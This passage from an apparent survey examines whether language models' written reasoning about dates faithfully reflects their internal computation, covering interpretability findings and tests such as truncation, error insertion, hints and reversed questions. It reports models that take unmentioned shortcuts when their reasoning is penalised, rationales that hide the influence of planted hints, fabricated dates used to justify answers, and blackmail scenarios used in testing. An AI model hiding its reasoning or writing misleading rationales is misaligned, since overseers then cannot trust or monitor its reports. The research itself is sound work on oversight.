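Task complexity should also favour stepwise reasoning when a model compares two durations from a timeline, which takes four dates, two subtractions and a comparison. Comparing two written durations takes only the comparison. TG-LLM's computed facts reduce the advantage of stepwise reasoning because they put many of the durations in the prompt. All of this is extrapolated from three-layer models that did only arithmetic, and the thresholds surely differ for a large pretrained model.

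### When training acts on the text

Valmeekam and colleagues tested reinforcement learning, which the synthetic study didn't cover, by continuing to train their maze models with the same type of reinforcement learning as Memory-T1. For the model trained on correct logs of open mazes, correct solutions rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those solutions with valid logs fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the model trained on the other type of maze, solutions improved and the logs stayed valid. So training for better answers can improve them a great deal while the steps get worse, though this doesn't always happen.

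Rewarding good steps or penalising bad ones is an obvious response that can go wrong. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google reported a training run in which a penalty meant to discourage the model from taking shortcuts also applied, by accident, to its written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

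The comparable mistake in a temporal system would be to penalise rationales that mention guessing a date. The model might then guess less, or it might keep guessing and write "2013 − 2005 = 8" in the usual format without mentioning the guess. A program that checks every date against the timeline is safer because it rejects false dates however confident the wording, although it still accepts guesses that happen to be correct.

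## How models compute dates internally, compared with the steps they write

A student model trained on TG-LLM's rationales writes "2013 − 2005 = 8" whether or not it got its answer by subtracting. Researchers have looked for the actual calculation in the numbers inside models, in most detail for weekdays and months. Llama-3.1-8B, a widely studied model, adds ordinary numbers and then converts the total to a month.

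### Reading and changing activations

A language model splits text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). At each layer, every token has a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Each layer updates these lists, partly by copying information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model predicts the next token from the last token's activations in the final layer.

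The simplest way to study a model's activations is to collect them for many prompts and look for patterns. For example, researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to read the day of the week from the activations. But a probe may pick up information that the model never uses. To find out what the model does use, researchers change the activations while it runs and see whether the answer changes.

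In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model completed it with "Austin". When they suppressed the activity that represented Texas and added activity for California, found using a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento" instead. It had been using the state as an intermediate step, although it wrote nothing about Texas.

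### Three ways to get from August to February

What month is six months after August? At least three methods give the right answer:

| Method | Working |
|---|---|
| Counting | September, October, November, December, January, February |
| Adding and converting | August is month 8, and 8 + 6 = 14. Then 14 − 12 = 2, which is February. |
| Rotating | Place the months 30° apart on a circle, with January at 30° and August at 240°. Six months is 180°, and 240° + 180° = 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or February. |

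A written rationale would probably count or add. All three methods work for every month and every interval, so correct answers can't show which one a model used.

The intermediate values can distinguish the two methods, because only the second produces the number 14. The second method also gives different sums for questions that end at the same point on the circle. Two months after January and four months after November are both March, at 90°, but adding gives 3 for the first and 15 for the second. If researchers can find a 3 and a 15 in the activations, the model is not just rotating around a circle of months.

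### Circles for weekdays and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for groups of related patterns. In both models they found the seven weekdays in order around a circle, and the twelve months around another. They then tested models on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", using every combination of starting point and interval up to one full cycle:

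| Model | Weekdays correct, out of 49 | Months correct, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles but did about as well as random guessing, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

To test whether the two larger models used their circles, Engels and colleagues took the token for the starting day or month and moved its position on the circle to that of another day or month. They set the rest of that token's activations to their average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing all of the token's activations. The position on the circle therefore carries most of the information the model needs about the starting day or month, especially for weekdays.

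*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) extends this to questions about recency, order and duration. Dates and times again formed regular shapes in the activations, though the shapes varied with the task and the prompt. Adding noise to the part of the activations that held the shape made answers worse, while the same amount of noise elsewhere had almost no effect. Bhatia and colleagues found that in languages with plenty of training text, the regularity of a model's internal layout of time predicted its accuracy better than the way it split dates into tokens did. In languages with little training text, the splitting seemed to be the main limit on accuracy.

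None of this explains how a model gets from the starting month to the answer. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, narrowed down where in the network this happens. They tested similar month prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which answered 95%, 85% and 70% of them correctly. Changing the activations at the token for the starting month or the interval affected the answer mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, while pushing the last token's activations towards a different answer worked mainly in the last third. This suggests that the models combine the month and the interval somewhere in the middle layers. Weekdays and clock times showed the same pattern.

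### Adding in base 10

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) locates the calculation inside Llama-3.1-8B, using questions like the one about August with intervals of one to 24 months.

The model answered every question correctly when the answer fell in the same calendar year, but only 55% when it had to go past December. If the model computed months by rotating around a circle, four months after November should be no harder than four months after January. However, questions that go past December also tend to have longer intervals, so the mistakes alone don't rule out rotation.

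Feucht and colleagues then isolated the part of the last token's activations that held the starting month and swapped it between prompts. If they put October into "two months after April", the model should answer "December" instead of "June". These swaps worked more than 95% of the time until partway through layer 18, where their success rate fell by about 80 percentage points. Swapping the answer started to work at the same point, so that is where the model combines the month with the interval. Their probes couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer at this token until layers 22 to 25, which is too late for the calculation to have used it.

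The most convincing evidence comes from swapping activations between month questions and plain sums. Putting activations from "6+8=" into a month question made the model answer "February", and swaps of this kind worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly. In the other direction, activations from "six months after August" were put into an unrelated sum. More than 60% of these swaps produced the expected total, here 14 (or sometimes 114), and none produced a month. Questions with the same answer but different totals, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers, which could not happen if the model represented only a position on a circle of months.

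The swaps also showed that when the model got a month question wrong, it had often added correctly and then failed to convert the total to a month. Across these questions, 63% of swaps produced the correct total. For example, the model gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but the correct total, 30, could still be in its activations. A rationale that explained such a wrong answer as an addition error would misidentify the failed step.

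The model does use circles to add, but they fit decimal numbers, not the calendar. It represents a total by its position on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For example, 14 has the same position as 4 and 24 on the circle of 10, but on the circle of 20 it is opposite 4 and has the same position as 34. Together, the positions identify the number. Feucht and colleagues learned these positions using only plain sums, then used them to change the total in "four months after March" from 7 to 6, which should change the answer from July to June. Such changes generally worked, but only at ten times the normal strength, so these circles may not be the whole mechanism.

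Most of the adding in layer 18 depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. Answers to month, weekday and hour questions depend almost entirely on neurons from the same group.

This conflicts with part of what Engels and colleagues concluded. Both teams found a circle at the token for the starting month. Engels and colleagues described such circles as the basic unit of computation for these questions, but in Llama-3.1-8B the circle only supplies the starting month, and the addition happens elsewhere. Engels and colleagues intervened on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which may calculate differently, although Llama 3 8B is closely related to Llama-3.1-8B.

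The base-10 finding covers only questions that count forward. Feucht and colleagues did not test "four months before July". They also did not ask how many months there are from July to September, which requires subtracting one date from another, as TG-LLM's duration rationales do. Nor did they work out how the model converts 14 to February.

### A continuous ring or seven separate days

Researchers also disagree about whether the space between two weekdays on the circle means anything. In Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented time continuously.

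*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) seems to support this. The researchers fitted a smooth curve through Llama-3.1-8B's average activations for each answer at layer 28, then moved the activations along it in small steps. On the way from Monday to Thursday, the model's most probable answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. When they moved the activations in a straight line instead, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Distances along the curve correlated with the changes in the model's output probabilities, at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months.

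But layer 28 comes ten layers after the model has added the numbers. By then the model is turning the answer into a word, so a smooth change there is not evidence about how it found the answer.

In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the activations along the ring at layer 2 instead. The output hardly changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between, which fits seven separate states better than a continuous ring. The pattern also appeared in Mistral 7B and, more weakly, in GPT-2 XL.

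They then looked for anything that might lie between days on the ring, such as clock times. In Llama-3.1-8B, sentences such as "It was 9 pm on Monday" moved the activations around the ring by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. If the ring measured time, noon and midnight would differ by half that gap, or at least 22°. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted the activations about as much as temporal ones did.

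In another test, the model had to predict the hour at which a train leaves on Wednesday. Moving the activations halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving them the same distance in a different direction, one that represented early and late, changed it by one to two hours. Activations for sentences about uncertain days, such as "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the ring, rather than falling between the two days.

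Gupta and colleagues reproduced both earlier observations, so the disagreement is over how to interpret them. Their case against a continuous ring is strong for time of day. The step-like changes are weaker evidence, because the outputs for weekday names contribute much of that pattern and low sensitivity may not reliably mark the states a model normally uses. Gupta and colleagues did not study how models add days, and a model could still rotate between seven fixed positions, so their result doesn't favour adding over rotating.

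### A sum and the model's account of it

The calendar studies don't include the models' own explanations. Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation with its internal computation for an ordinary addition, 36 + 59. They found two parallel routes inside the model. One estimated that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is near 92. The other used the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, these give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

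They then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. When they traced the answer in this longer conversation, they found the same two routes as before. The explanation is sound, because the method it describes does give 95, but it isn't faithful.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the difference between how the model adds and how it explains its addition to its training. It learned to write explanations by imitating those in its training data, and it learned to add through a separate process that rewarded correct predictions. A student model trained on another model's rationales could also end up explaining its answers differently from how it computes them.

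The model also uses the last-digit route for dates, even in text with no visible sum. In one example, it had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1995, or 1959 + 36. The activity for "6 plus 9" appeared here as well. Replacing it with activity for "9 plus 9" changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998.

Llama-3.1-8B's circle of 10 also tracks the last digit of a sum, so two models studied with different methods seem to split addition in similar ways. The comparison with rationales is less direct, because Claude wrote its explanation after the answer, while a model writes a rationale before its answer and can use it to produce that answer.

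### Reasoning compressed into one token

A model can also learn to answer date questions with almost no readable steps. In *RuPLaR*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to produce "soft tokens", which are weighted blends of ordinary tokens, instead of a written rationale. For the step "20 × 1.20 = 24", the soft token blends the numbers and the multiplication sign, with extra weight on the result.

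They tested this on Date Understanding, a set of questions like the one about the delayed concert. Another model, DeepSeek, first rewrote the solutions as symbolic steps, such as a date plus one day. Their model, by default a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, then answered 82.4% of the test questions correctly while producing an average of 1.0 soft tokens.

The test had only 74 questions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 72% and 89%. Luo and colleagues don't report how well the same model does on these questions with full written steps or with none, so it isn't clear how much the soft token helped. They do make the comparison for school mathematics, where the model scored 46.0% with about three soft tokens and 49.4% with full rationales. An earlier method that trains a model to answer without any steps scored 19.8%.

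The compression is also smaller than it sounds. The model learns to produce one soft token for each symbolic step, so an average of 1.0 suggests that nearly all of the questions had only one step. The result of that step is the answer, and the soft token may be little more than an early version of it. Still, a small model got most of these questions right without writing any sentences about dates, which suggests that some sentences in a longer rationale may be unnecessary.

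### When the model writes its steps

In most of these experiments, models with 8 billion parameters or fewer answered without writing out steps. The experiments show that models can work out a date by a method they would be unlikely to write down, but not that they use this method whenever they write a rationale.

Writing steps changes how a model calculates the month six months after August. Once it has written "September, October, November", it needs only the last of these to continue. Once it has written "8 + 6 = 14", it only has to convert 14 to a month. But a model like Llama-3.1-8B could work out "February" before it writes "September", and then count towards an answer it already has.

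Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of the research on Claude, includes a few cases in which the model did write its steps. When it worked out the square root of 0.64, its internal activity included the intermediate step of finding the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When the prompt contained a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to it. Those steps resemble the invented dates 2007 and 2015 in the hinted rationale about the company.

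These are individual examples, and Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic also says that understanding the results for a prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours of human work, whereas a modern model's reasoning can be thousands of words long. For most temporal rationales, it is more practical to change a written date and see whether the answer changes, which doesn't require access to activations.

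## Testing whether the answer depended on the rationale

A dependence test changes a model's rationale or its question and checks whether the answer changes too. Common tests cut the rationale short, insert an error into it, plant a hint in the question, or ask the question the other way round.

### Cutting the rationale short

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model is old, but researchers still use the procedure:

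1. The model writes a rationale and answers the question.
2. The testers cut the rationale after each sentence in turn, starting with no sentences at all.
3. At each cut, the model answers from what is left.
4. The testers count how often this answer matches the one it gave after the full rationale.

If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after five, the other four sentences didn't affect the answer. To get a single score, Lanham and colleagues plotted the share of matching answers against the share of the rationale kept, and took the area above the curve. A score of 0 means that cutting the rationale never changed the answer. The table shows five of the eight sets, and scores from a second test that inserts errors.

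| Questions | Score, cutting | Score, inserting errors | Accuracy without rationale (%) | Accuracy with rationale (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA, algebra problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA, logic questions | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| HellaSwag, text completion | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| ARC, harder school science | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC, easier school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

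On the two ARC sets, the rationale changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% on AQuA. The gain in accuracy from writing steps doesn't reliably show how much the answer depended on them. The gain on LogiQA was only one point, yet LogiQA ranked second for dependence on the rationale. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model relied on its rationale most when it couldn't answer well without one. They also found that larger models depended less on their rationales for most tasks, and that models depended less on them for easier addition problems.

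On simple date questions, current models' answers would probably depend very little on the written rationale. GPT-5.4 counts the days between two events almost perfectly with no written steps, so cutting its rationale would hardly ever change the answer. Cutting shows only whether the model needed to write the steps, so this result wouldn't show whether the model ignores the subtraction it has written or uses it despite being able to answer without it.

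The score also depends on how sure the model was at the start. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured this for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They took the probability *P(Aᵢ | Q)* that a model gives to each of the *n* possible answers before it writes anything, and calculated

> entropy = − (1 / log n) · Σ P(Aᵢ | Q) log P(Aᵢ | Q)

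The entropy is 0 if the model puts all its probability on one answer and 1 if it gives every answer the same probability. For a true-or-false question, a probability of 99% for one answer gives an entropy of 0.08, and 60% gives 0.97. When Mistral-7B's entropy on a commonsense question was lower, its rationales were shorter, argued less against the other options and more often supported the answer that was most probable at the start.

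Differences between two models' cutting scores therefore partly reflect how certain each model was before it wrote its rationale. Wan and colleagues deal with this by grouping questions with similar entropy and comparing within the groups, and a tester could do the same with temporal questions. Still, a low score due to prior certainty can be the right result. If a model has settled on "true" before it writes anything and no rationale would change its answer, its rationale is post-hoc.

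### Inserting an error

Lanham and colleagues had another model rewrite one sentence of a rationale so that it contained a mistake. The original model then continued from that sentence and answered. In one AQuA problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model had multiplied the two figures and correctly answered 7.2%. After the 24% became 20%, it worked out 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. (The correct option was in fact slightly nearer to 6%.)

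The question sets ranked in nearly the same order as in the cutting test. The scores probably understate slightly how much the answers depended on the rationale, because up to a fifth of the inserted sentences were not plausible mistakes.

A model that continues writing after an inserted error can correct it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a stricter design, which corrupts one step, deletes everything after it, and makes the model answer from the remaining text. If the answer changes, either the error or the missing steps could be the cause. To separate them, a tester can cut the correct rationale at the same place and compare the answers.

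### Changing a date in Thompson's story

Temporal questions allow a more exact version of this test, because the timeline and the rationale contain the same dates and a tester can change either. Thompson owned his company from 1942 to 1967 (25 years) and was married from 1947 to 1953 (6 years), so the statement that the ownership lasted longer is true. If a tester changes the end of the ownership from 1967 to 1945, the ownership lasts 3 years and the statement becomes false. Changing it to 1960 would not show which date the model used, because the answer would be "true" with either date.

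The edited rationale should stop before the comparison so that it doesn't give away the answer:

> He owned the company from 1942 to 1945, which is 3 years. The marriage ran from 1947 to 1953, which is 6 years.

The tester has to change the duration as well as the date. If the text still gave 25 years, a model that relied on the written duration would answer "true" and appear to have ignored its rationale. TG-LLM's computed facts, which may include "1967 − 1942 = 25", also have to change whenever the timeline does.

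The tester then makes the change in the rationale only, in the timeline only, and in both. The model's three answers form a pattern:

| Changed in rationale only | Changed in timeline only | Changed in both | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | False | The answer follows the written steps |
| True | False | False | The answer follows the timeline |
| True | True | True | The answer follows neither, perhaps because the model has a habit of answering that a business outlasts a marriage |
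| False | False | False | The model answers "true" only if the steps and the timeline both support it |
| True | True | False | The model answers "true" if either one supports it |

An answer that follows the timeline is the hardest to interpret. The model may not have used its rationale, or it may have corrected the planted "1945" to 1967 from the timeline. In that case, it could still have relied on its written durations the first time, when they agreed with the timeline, so overriding a planted error doesn't prove that the original rationale was post-hoc.

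Letting the model write more before it answers sometimes shows which explanation is right. If it writes that the timeline gives 1967, it has clearly reread the timeline. If it answers "true" without writing anything more, both explanations remain possible. The tester could also delete the timeline once the rationale is finished, but the model would then have only the rationale to work from and would probably follow it. That would show that the model can use its written steps, but not that it used them when the timeline was available.

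Asking for a duration gives more information than asking for a comparison. If the question is how long Thompson owned the company, the tester can change 1967 to 1966. The model will then answer 24 if it uses the edited text and 25 if it uses the original. Such a small change is also less conspicuous. With either kind of question, one story is weak evidence, so the test needs many, including some in which the marriage lasts longer. The tester should also record the probability of each answer, because an edit could lower the probability of "true" from 99% to 70% without changing the answer.

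One objection to all such edits is that the model would never have written the new text itself. *Thought Branches* (2025) supports this objection with an experiment on scenarios in which a model might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Handwritten sentences inserted into the reasoning had almost no effect on what the model did. Sentences of similar meaning had larger effects when they were taken from the model's own continuations, sampled many times from the same point. So a model may ignore an edit because it would not have written the new text, even if its answer does depend on its reasoning.

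This weakens tests in which the answer stays the same more than tests in which it changes. If the model answers "false" after reading "1945", the written date affected the answer, however unnatural it was. A tester can reduce the problem by sampling many rationales and selecting those in which the model made its own dating error. GPT-3.5 might make such errors fairly often on questions where the computed facts make them easy to make. A strong model would rarely make one, and the questions on which it did would probably be unusual in other ways too.

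Training also affects the result, since a student trained on counterfactual examples like SCOTT's should follow the edited rationale.

### Planting a hint

Hint tests change the prompt rather than the rationale. The tester asks a question once without a hint and once with a hint towards a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint evidently caused the switch, and the tester checks whether the rationale mentions it. With Thompson's story, the hint might be "A historian thinks the answer is false". The model would fail if it switched to "false" and wrote that Thompson gave up the company in 1945, without mentioning the historian.

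*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the best-known results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in worked examples so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position for new questions too, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their rationales never mentioned the pattern and argued for whichever option the model had chosen. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues put an explicit answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, though all four models are now old.

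Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a rationale can leave something out and still be accurate about what it includes. Any short text about a model's computation has to be selective, because the computation is spread over many parallel operations. They first reproduced the usual result with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, finding that at least 80% of the rationales for switched answers didn't mention the hint. They then examined those rationales in other ways.

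Replacing a rationale that didn't mention the hint with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one combination of model and hint type, so the rationale had affected the answer in those cases. Another test used 128 rationales for each question to estimate the chance that at least one in a given number of attempts would mention the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, this chance was close to 90% in 16 attempts for Gemma-3-4b and below 50% for the other two models. When the hint was a mark beside the answer or a line of metadata, the chance barely rose with more attempts.

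If each rationale has a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. The 90% is therefore limited reassurance, since someone who reads a single rationale would still miss the hint 87% of the time.

Their most useful experiment separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let *x* be the question and *c* the rationale written without a hint. Let *x_h* and *c_h* be the question and rationale with the hint, and *p_h* the probability of the hinted answer. Then

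> direct effect = average of p_h(x_h, c) − p_h(x, c)
>
> indirect effect = average of p_h(x, c_h) − p_h(x, c)

The direct effect is the change in an answer's probability when the hint is added to the question but the ordinary rationale is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the hint is left out but the rationale it produced is kept. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the probability of "false" in Thompson's case is 5% with no hint and an ordinary rationale. It rises to 40% if the historian's opinion is added, and to 70% if the opinion is left out but the rationale has the company closing in 1945. The direct effect is 35 percentage points and the indirect effect is 65, so most of the hint's influence passes through the written steps.

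Zaman and Srivastava found that the professor's opinion had clear indirect effects in all three small models, even though the rationales never mentioned the professor. These rationales therefore influenced the answer, but that doesn't make them faithful. The rationale with the false 1945 date helps produce the answer "false", but readers will still be mistaken about why the model chose that date.

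The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Barez and colleagues agree that a rationale need not report every internal computation, as long as it includes the factors that mattered, and an opinion that reverses the answer seems to be one of them. Zaman and Srivastava admit that the model they used to detect mentions of the hint was unreliable, finding only 31% of the mentions that people found. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated two of their tests on rationales that contained none of the hint's words.

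A hint test can find only the influence that the tester planted. It can't reveal a habit that the model picked up in training.

### Asking a question and its reverse

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful rationales without adding cues to the prompts to bias the answers. They asked models questions such as "Was film A released later than film B?" and, separately, "Was film B released later than film A?" If the dates differ, one answer must be yes and the other no. If a model answers yes to both, with a plausible rationale each time, at least one rationale contains a mistake. If this happens repeatedly, something other than the dates is probably affecting the model's answers.

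The test used 9,668 questions in 4,834 pairs, covering 29 properties. Six are dates: the release of books, films and songs, the publication of newspaper articles, and the births and deaths of historical figures. Two are lengths of time, the running times of films and people's ages at death. Eighteen are latitudes and longitudes. The models received no timeline or article, so they had to rely on facts learned in training.

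To make the questions hard, Arcuschin and colleagues chose fairly obscure people, places and works. Release dates were at least two years apart. A language model removed ambiguous questions, and one of the researchers then checked 300 of the remaining pairs by hand and judged 2% ambiguous. The filtering made a large difference to the measured rates of unfaithfulness, which ranged from 3.2% to 19.6% in earlier versions of the dataset with weaker filters and from 0.04% to 13.5% in the final version.

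Each model answered every question ten times. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Over all questions of that kind, such as those asking which film came out later, the model's answers leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points from an even split.
- The question it did worse on was one whose correct answer went against that lean.

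Suppose film A came out later than film B. A model answers yes in nine of ten attempts when asked whether A came out later, and in seven of ten when asked whether B did. Its accuracy is therefore 90% on the first question and 30% on the second. If it also answers yes to 58% of all such questions about films, the pair counts as unfaithful.

Suppose that a model has learned the wrong date for film A and so always treats A as the earlier film. It answers no to one question and yes to the other, and its accuracy is 0% on both, so the pair doesn't count. The conditions are meant to detect contradictory answers, so they exclude consistent answers based on a wrong date.

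These were the rates for 12 of the 16 models and settings:

| Model | Unfaithful pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens of thinking | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.23 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 1.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17 |
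| Qwen 32B | 4.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49 |

The lowest rate is two pairs in 4,834, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's is seven. Models that reason at length before answering generally did better, but Claude's rate is low partly because it sometimes declined to answer. With the short limit on thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave no clear answer at least once for 27.1% of the questions. With the long limit, this fell to 6.5%, and the model sometimes made up reasons for answering yes or no.

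These rates pool all 29 properties, so they aren't specific to questions about dates. Most of the properties are coordinates, which leave room for excuses that dates don't. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes produced the argument that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. A model can get a release date wrong, but it would be hard to argue that two release dates can't be compared.

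Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave contradictory answers about which of two Indian films, *Taal* and *Puratchikkaaran*, came out later. Thinking before each answer, it answered that *Taal* came out later in all 25 attempts, but when the question was reversed, it answered that *Puratchikkaaran* came out later in 23 of 25. It always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999, but one rationale for the original question dated *Puratchikkaaran* to 1990, and one for the reversed question dated it to 2013. Each rationale compares its two years correctly, so a program that checked only the arithmetic and logic would pass both.

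The model could not reliably give the release year of *Puratchikkaaran*. When asked directly, it replied without thinking first that it didn't know, but gave years from 1987 to 2013 when it did think first. It acknowledged some doubt in 32% of its thinking about the two films, but never in its final replies.

The model may have decided on "yes" and picked a year to suit, but the wording of a question could also affect which facts a model recalls. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that they haven't ruled this out, and one of their own examples fits it quite well. GPT-4o had to say whether a Chinese woman called Zhao E died before Bernard degli Uberti, an Italian cardinal who died in 1133. In all ten attempts, it described her as a warrior or heroine of the Han dynasty, which ended in 220. With the names reversed, it described her as a twelfth-century poet in six of ten attempts. Yet seven of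 the ten answers to the reversed question were still correct, so the new identity often didn't help to justify a particular answer. Perhaps starting the question with the name of a twelfth-century cardinal made the model more likely to recall a twelfth-century poet.

Differences in the facts recalled can't explain every unfaithful pair. Among the eight models with at least 30 such pairs, a median of 18% of the pairs used the same facts in both rationales but argued differently. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe on the activations before any reasoning predicted about two thirds of the variation in how far the model's answers leaned towards yes across different kinds of question. That figure is from the best of many layers and positions, so it somewhat overstates how well the probe predicts.

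The reversed-question test would work on TGQA's true-or-false questions, where the timeline is in the prompt and recall matters much less. But it wouldn't catch every post-hoc rationale. A student that always answers that a business outlasts a marriage will say "true" when asked whether Thompson's ownership was longer and "false" when asked whether his marriage was, which are consistent answers. The tester has to change the durations in the timeline to expose this habit, as in the date-changing test. Arcuschin and colleagues make the more general point that such consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't establish it.

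### Judging a single rationale

All of these tests produce rates over many questions, while someone with one answer in front of them wants to know about that answer. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, built a dataset for this purpose. Four models, among them GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote more than 1,000 rationales for questions about logic, algebra, biology and common misconceptions. Two experts then labelled each rationale as faithful or unfaithful:

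| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

The experts considered the rationale unfaithful for about 23% of the correct answers. Whether an answer is correct is almost useless for predicting whether its rationale is faithful. Classifying a rationale as faithful only when the answer is right would match the experts' judgments in 68% of cases, compared with 67% for classifying every rationale as faithful.

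Shen and colleagues tested eleven detection methods. Some edit the rationale, some use the model's probabilities, and others use a language model as a judge. They found detection harder in knowledge-heavy subjects and for rationales from more advanced models. Both findings are discouraging for temporal questions about real people, though less so for invented stories like Thompson's.

The experts who labelled the rationales could not observe how the models reached their answers, so they looked for visible signs in the text, most often skipped steps. More than half of the rationales they called unfaithful had gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps, which are closer to failures of soundness than of faithfulness. A detector that agrees with these labels is useful for predicting a careful reader's judgment, but it doesn't test faithfulness.

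### The reasoning models of 2026

Almost all of the published numbers come from models released in 2025 or earlier. For newer models, the main source is what developers disclose. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) audited disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026. None of the three reported a full set of faithfulness tests. OpenAI and Anthropic published some results, but they used different methods, so nobody can compare their models on faithfulness.

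Davies and Bearman argue for using several tests because each detects a different failure. Hints reveal rationales written to support an answer the model had already reached. Cutting or editing a rationale reveals cases in which the model needs the extra text to compute its answer but the words don't describe that computation. Rewording a rationale without changing its meaning reveals hidden codes, since a model that relied on the exact words would do worse. When Lanham and colleagues tested rewording in 2023, accuracy stayed about the same.

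The developers' reported results are mixed. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reports in its documentation that GPT-6 Astra's rationales are less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios, and that the model can do a much wider range of tasks without writing a rationale. The model is also much better at reshaping its reasoning on request. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its audits, but less of it in its more powerful models. Google DeepMind doesn't report faithfulness systematically.

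Models can do a growing range of tasks without a rationale, which matters most for date questions because dates and durations are among the easier things they do. Lanham and colleagues found that answers depended less on the rationale as tasks got easier for the model. If that pattern holds, most of a 2026 model's answers on TGQA would stay the same wherever its rationale was cut short. Outsiders would have trouble checking this, because developers often don't release the raw rationales.

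### Tests on temporal questions

No published study seems to cut or edit rationales on a temporal dataset such as TGQA, TimeQA or TempReason, or to do so with a student bootstrapped on temporal rationales. The accuracy scores and error counts that Xiong and colleagues report don't test whether the answer depended on the rationale. The closest test of a student is SCOTT's word-scrambling test on commonsense questions.

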